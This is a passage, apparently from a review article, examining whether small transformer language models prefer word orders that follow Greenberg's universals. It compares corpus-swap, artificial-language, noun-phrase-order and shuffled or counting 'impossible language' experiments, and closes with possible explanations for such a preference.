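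Arzt and colleagues then compared languages that follow particular universals with counterparts that break them. The models showed no preference for languages that follow the universals linking adpositions and adjectives to the basic order. At 10 MB, they did significantly better with languages that break two other universals, those that put objects before subjects, although subjects come first in most languages, and those that combine verb–object and relative-clause order in ways real languages tend to avoid.

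Some preferences changed with the amount of training. With 5 MB of training data, SOV was the easiest basic order and VSO the hardest. With 10 MB, the three orders with the verb before the subject were the easiest, and SVO was the hardest. In languages with the subject before the verb, head-initial settings were easier at the start of training, by up to 28 points of perplexity, but by step 100 head-final settings were easier.

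### The same design on 68 real languages

Arzt and colleagues also tested Goldfish, a set of small GPT-2-style models that each learn one real language. For 68 languages, Goldfish has models trained on four amounts of text, adjusted so that each amount holds about the same content in every language. The researchers tested them on the same sentences in translation. Perplexity isn't comparable between languages that divide text into different tokens, so they used

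bits per English character = total surprisal of the translation ÷ number of characters in the English version.

The denominator is the same for every language, so a lower number means the model needed fewer bits to encode the same content. The table gives the median for each group.

| Training text | SVO (32 languages) | SOV (22 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MB | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 10 MB | 2.00 | 2.02 |
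| 100 MB | 1.55 | 1.64 |
| 1 GB | 1.32 | 1.45 |

With 5 MB of data there was no difference, but with 1 GB the SOV languages needed about 10% more bits. The easiest languages at 1 GB were SVO languages with mostly head-initial orders, which is the opposite of the result on artificial languages.

Arzt and colleagues attribute the gap to the data. Languages with plenty of digital text tend to have cleaner text, and most of them are SVO. Results from three sets of multilingual models fit this account. SVO languages did better in two of the sets. In the third, BLOOM, SOV languages did better, though not significantly, and 21 of BLOOM's 28 SVO languages were Niger-Congo languages, most with very little training text.

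The gap in the Goldfish models still grew with more data when the researchers controlled for word complexity, the resources available in each language and the share of text from web crawls. These controls slowed its growth by only about 20%. The researchers had no direct measure of text quality, so their explanation is reasonable but untested.

This comparison is weak evidence about harmony because only five of the 54 SVO and SOV languages break the adposition correlation, by the labels Arzt and colleagues assigned. Amharic, Persian and Tajik are SOV with prepositions, and Estonian and Finnish are SVO with postpositions. SVO and SOV languages can differ in difficulty for many reasons other than harmony.

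### Why do the two methods disagree?

The clearest conflict concerns adpositions, because both methods include a change to adpositions alone. The table compares each preference's prediction with the results from Xu and colleagues' test pairs for the changed order.

| Change | Preference for harmony | Preference for head-final orders | Corpus-swap result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English gets postpositions | harder | easier | harder |
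| Japanese gets prepositions | harder | harder | harder |

The head-final preference in artificial languages therefore can't explain the corpus-swap result, because it predicts the wrong outcome for English. A head-initial preference can't either, because it predicts the wrong outcome for Japanese.

Rewriting errors could explain both rows of the table. They make an altered corpus harder to learn whichever way the adposition moves. The artificial languages contain no such errors, and models trained on them show no harmony preference. This is weak evidence that errors caused the corpus-swap result, because artificial languages also differ from rewritten English in many other ways.

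The two kinds of study may disagree partly because they used different measures. The strongest corpus-swap evidence came from minimal pairs that differ in word order. The artificial-language studies relied mainly on perplexity, which also gave mixed results in the corpus-swap experiment. El-Naggar and colleagues did use minimal pairs, but the incorrect sentence in each pair had a wrong case marker or the wrong kind of verb, not a wrong word order. Testing artificial-language models on sentences with a misplaced adposition would be an easy way to find out whether the measure matters.

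Xu and colleagues also trained on more data, using 100 million words per language, at least 50 times as much text as Arzt and colleagues used for each artificial language. In one suggestive parallel between the studies, altered Japanese, which is more head-initial than the original, had lower perplexity early in training but lost that advantage later in GPT-2, as head-initial settings did in artificial languages with the subject first. However, the overall preference for head-final settings in the artificial languages was the same at 5 MB and 10 MB, so there is no sign yet that more data would turn it into a preference for harmony.

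The most important difference may be that artificial text has no meaning. In real English, "ate" makes some objects much more likely than others. A model trained on randomly chosen words can learn only which categories of word follow which. Arzt and colleagues found that this changes which parts of a sentence are hard to predict. In the artificial languages, subjects had the lowest surprisal and verbs the highest, while the reverse was true in real languages. They suggest that the head-final preference may partly reflect how predictable each category is in a grammar without meaning.

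This doesn't show that meaning produces a preference for harmony. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld found that the strength of association between particular nouns and modifiers did not explain which modifier orders their models preferred, even though the models had learned from real text. None of these studies has tried a more direct test, which would replace every noun, verb and adjective in both ordinary and rewritten English with a random word of the same class. If the rewritten version were still harder to learn, the lack of meaning in artificial languages could not explain the conflict.

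## Do models follow the limits on noun-phrase order?

Models follow these limits only in part, and the result depends on the test. The limits come from Greenberg's twentieth universal, which concerns the order of a noun and its modifiers in phrases like "these two blue vases". It doesn't involve the verb, so it is separate from the correlations, but it has fewer exceptions than they do. Several of the possible orders are not the normal order of any known language. GPT-2 models predicted text with these unattested orders about as well as text with common ones, though they did slightly worse on the unattested orders in a more targeted test. Models that had never seen two such modifiers in one phrase usually preferred the English order.

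### Universal 20

The universal covers demonstratives ("these"), numerals ("two") and adjectives ("blue"). If all three come before the noun, they come in that order, as in English. If they follow the noun, they come either in the same order ("vases these two blue") or in the reverse order ("vases blue two these", as in Thai).

There are 24 ways to arrange the four words, including those with modifiers on both sides of the noun. Dryer (2018), in *On the order of demonstrative, numeral, adjective, and noun*, counted the normal orders of 576 languages. Cinque (2025), in *The superiority of a movement approach to Greenberg's Universal 20*, used 2,281 languages, chosen because grammars of them were available. The table gives both counts for some of the orders. An asterisk marks the orders tested in a language-model study described below.

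| Order | Example | Dryer | Cinque |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun, adjective, numeral, demonstrative | vases blue two these | 182 | 652 |
| demonstrative, numeral, adjective, noun* | these two blue vases | 113 | 457 |
| demonstrative, numeral, noun, adjective* | these two vases blue | 40 | 190 |
| demonstrative, adjective, noun, numeral* | these blue vases two | 12 | 52 |
| noun, demonstrative, numeral, adjective | vases these two blue | 8 | 93 |
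| noun, numeral, demonstrative, adjective* | vases two these blue | 1 | 0 |
| adjective, numeral, noun, demonstrative* | blue two vases these | 0 | 0 |

*The optimal placement of the head in the noun phrase* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2024) reprints Dryer's counts in full, and they fit the first half of the universal well. Of the 118 languages that put all three modifiers before the noun, 113 use the English order. The second half is too strict, since 61 of the 251 languages that put all three after the noun use an order that Greenberg's wording excludes.

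Dryer found 18 of the 24 orders and Cinque found 14. Only 11 of Dryer's languages have the four disputed orders, and Cinque argues that these languages also allow other orders, so the disputed order may not be the basic one. Neither linguist found the remaining six orders, such as "blue two these vases".

Most of the common orders mirror the way the meanings combine. Culbertson, Schouwstra and Kirby (2020) explain in *From the world to word order* that in "these two blue vases", "blue" first describes the vases, "two" then counts the blue vases, and "these" locates the group. An order mirrors this structure if each step adds a word at either edge of the phrase. Eight of the 24 possible orders do, and they cover 480 of Dryer's 576 languages, or 83%.

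Cinque believes the missing orders are impossible. In his theory, every language starts from the English order, and only the noun, or a phrase containing it, can move. The Thai order results when "vases" moves in front of "blue", then "vases blue" moves in front of "two", and finally "vases blue two" moves in front of "these". The order "blue two these vases" would require the adjective to move without the noun, which the theory rules out. Culbertson and colleagues are more cautious, because linguists have carefully analysed noun phrases in only a small sample of languages and any one order could be missing by chance, so "unattested" is a safer word than "impossible".

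### Models that see the unattested order

In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages from four families: nine Indo-European languages, Turkish, Chinese and Arabic. The text had the same sentences in every language, so no language had easier subject matter than another. It came to about a million sentences, or 10 million words in the English version, from sources such as film subtitles, TED talks and the Bible. They trained three models on each version of each language and tested them on 10,000 other parallel sentences.

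The noun-phrase experiment used only English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese, because the parser could divide sentences into phrases accurately enough only in these four. A program put the determiner, numeral, adjective and noun of each noun phrase into one fixed order and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Yang and colleagues tried the five orders marked in the table and, as a control, shuffled the same words at random within each phrase.

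Perplexity did not distinguish the attested orders from the unattested ones. All five fixed orders had lower perplexity than the original text in all four languages, although the difference was significant only in English. Random shuffling raised perplexity, so the reordering affected enough words to change perplexity.

The likely reason is that a fixed order makes text more predictable. English usually puts numerals before adjectives but allows "a beautiful five days", and the program removes this variation. A fairer comparison is with text in which the program has imposed the language's usual order everywhere. Both texts are then edited, unlike in the corpus-swap experiment, and the unattested orders were still no harder to predict than the usual one.

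Perplexity may also be too insensitive to test this, because few phrases contain several modifiers. In "vases two these blue", any two of the modifiers are in an order that some language uses after the noun, so the phrase is unusual only when all three are present. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld found that only about 2.5% of six million English Wikipedia sentences had a noun phrase with at least two of the three kinds of modifier. Yang and colleagues also counted articles and possessives as determiners, so many of the words they moved, such as "the" and "his", fall outside Universal 20.

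Their generalisation test looked at the order directly. They paired each test sentence that the program had changed with its reordered version and calculated

ΔGenScore = share correct for the original model − share correct for the reordered model.

A model is correct on a pair if it gives the higher probability to the version that matches its training text. The score is the accuracy of the model trained on the original language minus that of the model trained on the reordered language, so a positive score means the first model was more reliable. For example, if the first were right on 98% of pairs and the second on 95%, the score would be 0.03.

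For the two unattested orders, the score was positive in all four languages. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign of a human-like bias, but the scores for the other orders weaken that interpretation. In English and Chinese, all five scores were positive, including the one for the language's own usual order. A preference for attested orders can't explain that result, but editing might, because the original model's correct answer is always a sentence that a person wrote, as in the changed-order test of Xu and colleagues. The Italian and Portuguese results are better evidence of a bias, since scores there were mixed for the attested orders but positive for both unattested ones. But these are two closely related languages, with three models for each version.

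### Shuffled and reversed sentences

Yang and colleagues also made nine impossible versions of each of the 12 languages by rearranging whole sentences. One version reversed the words of every sentence. Four rearranged tokens within windows of two, three, five or ten, and another put all the even-numbered tokens before the odd-numbered ones. The last three shuffled each sentence in a way that depended only on its length. Every version followed a fixed rule, so a program could restore the original.

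In 11 of the 12 languages, models had lower average perplexity on the real language than on any of the nine altered versions at every checkpoint. The exception was Italian, where swapping every two tokens gave slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not significant. Shuffling within smaller windows raised perplexity less than shuffling within larger ones, and the length-based shuffles raised it more than the windowed ones.

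Some of these gaps faded with training. At the last checkpoint, all nine versions were still significantly harder in Russian, Turkish and Dutch, but only four were in English, and none were in French or Italian. English with its words reversed no longer differed significantly from ordinary English. With three models per version, though, a test can miss a real gap.

The separation was weaker across languages. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three. A simple classifier that sorted real languages from impossible ones by perplexity alone reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. This comparison is hard to interpret because each language had its own tokenizer, a problem that doesn't affect the comparisons within a language.

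Yang and colleagues suggest that the noun-phrase orders were easy because the words of each phrase stayed together, whereas the shuffles separated them. If so, these models are sensitive to whether phrases stay intact but have little trouble with unusual word orders inside them.

### Models that never see the order

By contrast, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld trained their models without direct evidence for any order of modifiers. Their August 2026 experiment used 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They replaced a sentence containing "these two vases", for example, with two versions, one containing "these vases" and the other "two vases".

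They trained five models at each of three sizes and tested them on 150 phrases, 50 for each pair of modifiers. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the order that mirrors meaning, such as "these two dogs", or to the reverse, "two these dogs". The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two, because each pair had the same number of phrases.

| Parameters | All phrases | Demonstrative and numeral | Average of the other two pairs |
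|---|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 76.0% | 94% | 67% |
| 110 million | 73.3% | 94% | 63% |
| 350 million | 70.0% | 80% | 65% |

Models of all three sizes favored the mirroring order more often than chance. The preference was strongest by far for demonstrative and numeral, and weakest for demonstrative and adjective. Size made little difference, but the larger models had slightly worse perplexity on ordinary test text, so they evidently didn't benefit from their extra capacity. The experiment therefore can't show what a better-trained large model would do.

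In a 2014 experiment that Culbertson and colleagues describe, English speakers learned an invented language in which modifiers follow the noun. They saw phrases with one modifier, like "vases blue" and "vases these", and then guessed how to translate "these blue vases". They consistently preferred "vases blue these", which mirrors the order in which the meanings combine, to "vases these blue", which keeps the English order of the modifiers. Their preference was strongest for demonstrative and adjective, the pair for which the models' preference was weakest. These two modifiers are also the furthest apart in the order in which meanings combine, so a preference for mirroring meaning would predict the human result. The models' similar choices may have a different cause.

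Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld tested one possible route. Culbertson and colleagues had proposed that learners could work out the structure from how closely words are associated, since "red" says more about which noun will follow than "two" does, and "two" says more than "this". The usual measure is pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [p(noun, modifier) ÷ (p(noun) × p(modifier))],

which is high if two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. In the training text it averaged 3.24 for adjectives, 2.59 for numerals and 0.82 for demonstratives, exactly the ranking the proposal needs. But on individual test phrases, putting the more closely associated modifier next to the noun matched the models' choice only 52% to 54% of the time.

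### Which design tests inductive bias?

Yang and colleagues asked whether a model can learn an order that its training text shows thousands of times. Every example uses that order, so a bias can appear only as slower learning or a few extra mistakes. A model with a clear preference for English order could still learn "vases two these blue" almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation.

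Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld tested which order a model favors when its training text doesn't settle the question. This is closer to a test of inductive bias. It also avoids the worst problem of corpus rewriting, because both orders in each test pair are new to the model and neither benefits from cleaner training text.

However, the models may have learned the order from other English phrases. The filter ignored articles, so phrases like "the two dogs" and "the fluffy dogs" stayed in the training text. A model can learn from "the dogs" and "these dogs" that "the" and "these" occupy the same position, and then put "these" before "two" because "the" comes before "two", without any preference for mirroring meaning. Articles can't explain everything, since they should help just as much with "these fluffy dogs", where the preference was weakest, and they give no obvious help with "two fluffy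 dogs".

Other clues may also have remained after filtering. The parser found 65,773 numerals after their nouns, as in "step 5", and 29,725 adjectives after nouns, but no demonstratives in that position. A model could learn from this that demonstratives belong at the front of a phrase, but that would again favour both pairs that include a demonstrative. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld also looked for phrases like "those two were very fast", in which the numeral stands in for a noun, and found none. That is surprising in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, so the search may have missed some. The filter could also have missed any phrase that the parser misread.

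A more basic difficulty is that when modifiers come before the noun, the English order is also the order that mirrors meaning. The human experiment put the modifiers after the noun, so copying their English order no longer mirrored meaning. Researchers could do the same with a model by moving each modifier after its noun in the filtered text and deleting the articles. If the model then preferred "vases blue these" to "vases these blue", traces of English order would be a much less likely explanation.

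## How do models handle shuffled, reversed and counting languages?

Shuffled sentences are much harder for small models to learn than ordinary ones, rules that count words are slightly harder, and reversed sentences are about as easy. But one study of nine languages found no consistent difference. All these changes are more drastic than those of Xu and colleagues, who moved one kind of phrase and produced languages that are rare but probably learnable. Shuffled and counting languages are impossible as human languages, so a model can learn them poorly without preferring harmonic word order. Reversal, however, leaves the word-order correlations intact.

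### Fifteen versions of English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, set the pattern for these experiments. They tested the claim, made by Noam Chomsky and others, that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. Linguists disagree about which languages are impossible, so the researchers chose rules they considered uncontroversially impossible. They created 12 impossible versions of BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words of English meant to approximate what a child hears, and added three controls.

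The table shows what the rules do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into the tokens "books", "he" and "lf". Most of the rules move tokens rather than whole words, so they can separate the pieces of a word.

| Version | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | a new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle (three versions) | one order for all sentences with the same number of tokens | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
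| Local shuffle (three versions) | the same rearrangement within every 3, 5 or 10 tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even-odd shuffle | every other token, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Full reversal | all tokens backwards | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Partial reversal | backwards from a random point | He cleans his very messy books . lf he |
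| Token counting | a marker four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Word counting | a marker four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

The control for the shuffles is unaltered English. The reversed versions also contain a special token at a random point (left out of the table), which makes the text less predictable. Their control is therefore English with the same token in the same place. In the counting versions, present-tense verbs lose their endings, and a separate marker shows whether the verb is singular (S) or plural (P). The control puts the marker right after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf."

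Kallini and colleagues trained five GPT-2 small models from scratch on each version, for 10 to 12 passes through the text. They then measured perplexity on 10,000 test sentences written in the same version.

### Shuffled sentences

The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles. Among the local shuffles, larger windows produced higher perplexity. The even-odd shuffle and the local shuffle with windows of three came closest to English, but English had the lowest perplexity throughout training.

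The random shuffle would be harder for any learner. Five different words have 120 possible orders, and if all are equally likely, even a perfect predictor needs log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits to account for the order. In real English, the words themselves rule out most of these orders. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* argues more generally that the impossible languages that are hard for models to learn are just more complex or more random. That explains the random shuffle, but the fixed shuffles are reversible and add almost no randomness. Their rule is complex, since it needs a separate order for every sentence length, but the difficulty of learning it comes from the model.

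Mayer Martins and colleagues made the strength of the shuffle adjustable and moved whole words, so no word came apart. They used speeches from the European Parliament in ten languages: English, Danish, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Latvian, Czech, Hungarian, Estonian and Finnish. For each sentence length, a program drew one order at random and applied it to every sentence of that length. The probability of drawing a given order was

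p(order) = e^(−θd) ÷ Z.

Here d is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to restore the original order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large positive value of the parameter θ almost always gives the original order, zero makes all orders equally likely, and a large negative value almost always gives the reverse. For "the cat sleeps", the probabilities are as follows.

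| Order | Swaps needed | θ = 1 | θ = 0 | θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sleeps | 0 | 49% | 17% | 2% |
| cat the sleeps | 1 | 18% | 17% | 7% |
| the sleeps cat | 1 | 18% | 17% | 7% |
| cat sleeps the | 2 | 7% | 17% | 18% |
| sleeps the cat | 2 | 7% | 17% | 18% |
| sleeps cat the | 3 | 2% | 17% | 49% |

The study trained 1,400 small transformers, five for each language at each of 28 strengths. In every language, surprisal rose as the order became more irregular and was highest around θ = 0.

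Shuffling did not harm models' performance significantly less on the five languages with freer word order, as a group, than on the five with fixed order, even though speakers of languages like Czech and Finnish can reorder words more freely. Statistics about vocabulary, such as how much of the text the 100 most common words cover, predicted a language's surprisal better than the label "free" or "fixed". At a given strength of shuffling, they explained 79% of the variation between languages on average, compared with 65% for the label. This advantage is tentative because there were only ten languages, several of them closely related.

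### Nine languages with no consistent difference

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2026) came to a very different conclusion in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. They trained GPT-2 on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages: English, Danish, German, French, Italian, Greek, Russian, Finnish and Hebrew. They altered each language in six ways, which gave 54 comparisons with a control. Real word order had the lower average perplexity during training in 28 of them, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.89). In most languages, the learning curves for real and altered word order nearly coincided.

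The alterations had different results, which the total does not show. Swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens made the text harder to model than the real order in eight of the nine languages. Reversing the whole sentence and exchanging its first and third tokens each did so in only two. The exchange moves just two tokens per sentence, so it could hardly raise perplexity much. Counting wins also gives a tiny gap the same weight as a large one.

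Ziv and colleagues probably did only one training run for each corpus. They report about an hour per run and 81 hours in all, which matches the number of corpora (nine languages, each with six alterations and three controls). The direction of a small gap could therefore be due to chance.

None of this explains why shuffling whole sentences had so little effect. Ziv and colleagues and Mayer Martins and colleagues both used one fixed order for each sentence length, kept words whole, and had four languages in common. Yet one study found that shuffling made languages much harder to learn, while the other mostly found no added difficulty. Yang and colleagues, who shuffled tokens in 12 languages, also found the shuffled versions harder.

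The most likely cause is the training setup. Unlike Kallini and colleagues, Ziv and colleagues did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and they used a different tokenizer. They accept that such choices could affect the results but argue that a sound method should not be so sensitive to them. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own result. A model that had learned only how common each word is would also show no effect of shuffling, because shuffling doesn't change the word counts. Comparing the models' perplexity with that of a table of word frequencies would show whether this happened.

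Ziv and colleagues also found that the real languages as a group were not easier than the altered ones. Russian and Italian had higher perplexity than every altered version of the other seven languages. This test is less informative than comparing a language with its own altered versions, because perplexity depends on how many different word forms a language has, and changing the word order doesn't change that number.

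Their target was the theory that people are born with biases specific to language. They set harmonic word order aside because more general learning mechanisms might explain it. So even if their result is correct, it is not evidence against a harmony bias.

### Rules that count

In Kallini and colleagues' experiment, the counting versions had nearly the same perplexity as their control. Because perplexity averages over every token, the researchers also measured surprisal at the marker. After "He clean", a model trained on the control should assign low surprisal to S and high surprisal to "his". They ran the equivalent test on the counting versions at the point where the marker belongs.

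All the models learned to predict the marker in the right place. The control models predicted it most strongly throughout training, and models that had to count tokens did better than those that had to count words. This last difference makes sense because models process text as tokens, so counting words requires them to track which tokens belong together.

To see how the models did this, the researchers ran a model on a sentence with a singular subject and replaced part of its internal state with the matching part from the same sentence with a plural subject. If the model then predicted P instead of S, that part carried the information about number. In all three versions, the information stayed at the subject until about the third of the model's 12 layers, then moved to the last token before the marker. The models trained on the counting rules learned the same solution as the control models,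 but the control models learned it sooner.

The amount of training text may affect how hard the counting rules are to learn. Jia and colleagues used the same rules with about 10 million words, a tenth as much text, and their GPT-2 had 33% higher perplexity than the control with word counting and 8% higher with token counting. Other details of the training may also have differed.

Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, objected that this comparison can't show a bias against counting. Linguists contrast two kinds of rule, claiming that people readily learn rules based on phrases but not rules based on counting. The standard example is English questions. Turning "The dog in the corner will bark" into "Will the dog in the corner bark?" moves the sixth word, while turning "The dog will bark" into a question moves the third. A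 rule that refers to the subject phrase picks out the right word every time, but no fixed count does.

In the word-counting language, the marker is four words from its verb, while in the control it is next to the verb. A model might therefore do worse on the word-counting language because of the distance rather than the counting. Both languages also contain all the phrase-based rules of ordinary English, such as those for questions and agreement, so the comparison doesn't test phrase-based rules.

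Hunter proposed comparing word counting with an equally unfamiliar rule that places the marker after the phrase following the verb, usually the verb's object.

| Four words after the verb | After the object |
|---|---|
| She paint the old garden fence S | She paint the old garden fence S |
| She paint the fence with care S | She paint the fence S with care |
| She paint it with a small S brush | She paint it S with a small brush |

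In both languages the marker can be some distance from the verb, but only one requires counting. If models learned the one that doesn't more easily, that would be evidence of a human-like preference. Experimenters would have to decide what the relevant phrase is in cases such as "look up the number", where linguists disagree about the structure.

Hunter's other proposal keeps the original control and changes the counting language, so that the marker comes four words after the position where an auxiliary like "will" would go. This gives "He always clean his messy S bookshelf". But the marker in the control always follows a verb, while in the counting language it can follow any kind of word, and the control might be easier for that reason alone.

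The adposition swap largely avoids this problem. "In Paris" and "Paris in" both follow a rule about phrases, and both keep the adposition next to its noun phrase. The swap's weakness is that a program edited only one of the two corpora.

### Reversal keeps the correlations

Almost every study has found that reversing whole sentences costs a model little or nothing.

| Study | Languages | Effect of full reversal |
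|---|---|---|
| Kallini and colleagues | English | perplexity close to the control |
| Jia and colleagues, GPT-2 | English | perplexity 1.1% higher |
| Ziv and colleagues | nine | no advantage for the real order in seven |
| Mayer Martins and colleagues | ten | surprisal nearly the same |
| *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* | English | loss of 1.81, compared with 0.83 |

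The exception is the last study, which trained only one model on each version, so the gap could come from something peculiar to that run or data set.

Reversal preserves Greenberg's correlations, because it changes the direction of every pair at once, so pairs that agreed with each other still agree. Mayer Martins and colleagues assume that reversal violates these correlations when they conclude from their result that models are largely insensitive to them.

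| Head and dependent | English | Reversed English |
|---|---|---|
| verb, object | eat sushi | sushi eat |
| adposition, noun phrase | from Tokyo | Tokyo from |
| auxiliary, verb | is eating | eating is |

The phrases on the right are also word-for-word translations of the Japanese ones. English puts verbs before objects and uses prepositions, while reversed English puts objects before verbs and uses postpositions. These are the two common combinations. Reversal also preserves exceptions to the correlations. Subjects tend to go on the same side of the verb as objects, but English puts only the subject before the verb, and reversed English puts only the subject after it.

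Reversal does break other tendencies. It turns subject–verb–object order into object–verb–subject order, which very few languages have, and it tends to put pronouns before the nouns they refer to. Reversed English may well be impossible as a human language for those or other reasons. But even a strong preference for harmony would not make it harder for a model to learn, so the small effect of reversal on learning is not evidence for or against a harmony bias.

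The reversal result counts against a strong preference for one head direction. All ten languages in the study by Mayer Martins and colleagues put the verb before the object, so their reversed versions put it after. Averaged over the different strengths of shuffling, the difference between the two directions was about 6% as large as the effect of irregular order. It slightly favoured the reversed versions, and the p-value of 0.0098 from ten languages implies that eight or nine of them showed the same preference. Mayer Martins and colleagues link this to a preference for head-initial grammars, but reversal makes verb phrases head-final. The result fits better with the head-final preference that transformers showed on most of the artificial languages, although the effect here is much smaller.

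Single-pair swaps slightly reduce a model's performance, but comparing them with reversal can't show whether broken harmony is the cause. The swaps both break harmony and introduce parser errors. Reversal does neither, because it preserves harmony and needs no parser, so either difference could explain why models handle it well even though every word moves.

### Judging sentences and producing them

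Perplexity may be the wrong measure of how impossible languages impair a model. Janarthan and colleagues asked which failure in learners might explain why no such language exists. Learners might be unable to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, or unable to produce good sentences. The results point to production, where the losses were much larger than on BLiMP, which tests the first ability.

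One possible reason is that small mistakes matter more when a model generates text than when it is tested on minimal pairs. On a minimal pair, the model only has to give the better sentence a slightly higher probability. To generate a correct sentence, it has to get every word right, and each mistake becomes part of the context for the next word. If the chance of a mistake were the same at every word, the share of sentences with no mistakes would fall quickly with length.

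| Words in the sentence | 2% chance of a mistake per word | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 60% |
| 20 | 67% | 36% |
| 40 | 45% | 13% |

Janarthan and colleagues suggest that impossible languages may be missing from the world's languages because speakers could not pass them on. A generation that produced few good long sentences would give the next generation poor examples to learn from.

A similar test would be easy to run on a single-pair swap. Researchers could take a model trained on English with postpositions, have it write new text, and count how often it put an adposition on the wrong side of its noun phrase. They would need to allow for errors in the training text, because the model would reproduce them.

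### What does size change?

The main shuffling studies all used small models, as did Xu and colleagues, so a larger model might learn all these languages easily. Jia and colleagues argue that it does. They trained GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 3.2 and five sizes of Qwen2.5 on text altered by the rules of Kallini and colleagues. The table shows the increase in perplexity over the control for some of the models.

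| Alteration | GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30% | 15% | 13% | 12% | 10% |
| Partial reversal | 10% | 7% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Word counting | 33% | 13% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Counting and partial reversal barely reduced the largest model's performance, but shuffling still clearly reduced it. As one would expect, the random shuffle was no easier for larger models, because it has no rule to learn.

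Size may not be the main reason for the improvement. The smallest Qwen model had smaller gaps than the Llama model with six times as many parameters. Within the Qwen family, the gap for the fixed shuffle hardly changed between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion. The two families also differ in other ways, including the amount of text they had already trained on, which Jia and colleagues put at 9 trillion tokens for Llama 3.2 and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5.

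The percentages also exaggerate the improvement on shuffled text. The larger models predict ordinary text much better, so the same percentage increase in perplexity is a larger proportional increase in bits per token. For GPT-2, the fixed shuffle added 0.66 bits per token to an average of 4.54, an increase of 15%. For the largest Qwen model, it added 0.23 bits to an average of 1.30, an increase of 17%. By this measure, shuffled text was about as hard for the Qwen model as for GPT-2, but word counting became much easier, with the increase falling from 9% to about 1%.

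Earlier training is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to word-order correlations. A model trained on ordinary English has already learned what the words mean and which of them go together, so it only has to learn the new order when it is trained on an altered version. Its earlier training data may also have included real languages with the same unusual combination of orders, such as Persian. How quickly it adapts is therefore weak evidence of which orders it would have learned more easily from scratch.

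A better test would train models of several sizes from scratch on larger versions of Xu and colleagues' corpora, because a large model can memorise a corpus as small as their 100 million words. If the gap between altered and original text disappeared as the models and corpora grew, the result would show that more size and data can close the gap, but not what caused it. A larger model with more text could overcome a mild bias, and it could also learn more of the parser's mistakes. The test would need the same controls for editing as the experiment on small models, such as a version with two pairs swapped together.

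## Why might a model prefer consistent word order?

The best-supported explanation is a bias toward local information. Models learn faster when words that help predict each other are close together, and consistent word order tends to keep them close. The other main explanations are simplicity, indirect evidence and communicative efficiency. No published study appears to have tested any of the four on text with a single pair swapped, and rewriting errors may account for part of the apparent preference.

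Arzt and colleagues found a preference for the word orders of languages with plenty of text. This kind of preference, which comes from the training data, can't be the cause here because each model in the swap experiment learned only one language.

### Simplicity

A consistent language takes less information to describe. Suppose a grammar has five correlation pairs and each can go in either direction. If every pair has its own setting, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars, and it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits to specify one. If a single setting fixes all five pairs, there are only two grammars, and 1 bit is enough. A learner that favours short descriptions, as people seem to in several areas of cognition, would start out favouring consistent languages. Xu and colleagues consider this a strong candidate explanation.

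However, 4 more bits would be far too few to show up in final perplexity. At a perplexity of 32, encoding each word takes 5 bits on average, so 100 million words take 500 million bits. Four more bits would increase that by less than one part in 100 million.

The saving could matter at the start of learning. A preference of 4 bits means starting odds of 2⁴ = 16 to 1 in favour of the consistent grammar. Suppose an ideal learner expects any rule to hold 99% of the time. Each postposition is then 99 times as likely in a language with postpositions as in one with prepositions, so a single clear example outweighs the starting odds. Neural networks need many more examples than this, but a 4-bit preference is very unlikely to last through 12 passes over the text.

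Simplicity might matter more if a network reuses the same internal components for verbs and adpositions when their orders match. It would then need less capacity for word order and have more for everything else, which could help a small model even at the end of training. This is only a possibility, because Xu and colleagues did not examine how their models work internally.

The idea of a single direction setting also has two problems. First, as Hahn and colleagues point out, it predicts too many correlations. For example, it predicts that the order of adjective and noun should correlate with the order of verb and object, but Dryer found that it doesn't. Second, consistent settings are just as simple to describe in the artificial languages as in real ones, yet transformers showed no general preference for them.

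### Indirect evidence

A learner may use one word order as a clue to another. If verbs come before their objects, it may expect adpositions to come before their nouns, even if it has seen few adpositions. Xu and colleagues suggest that simplicity could affect what a learner infers from its input in this way, so the two explanations are compatible. To make the inference, the learner has to treat verbs and adpositions as similar, and a bias toward simple grammars could be the reason it does.

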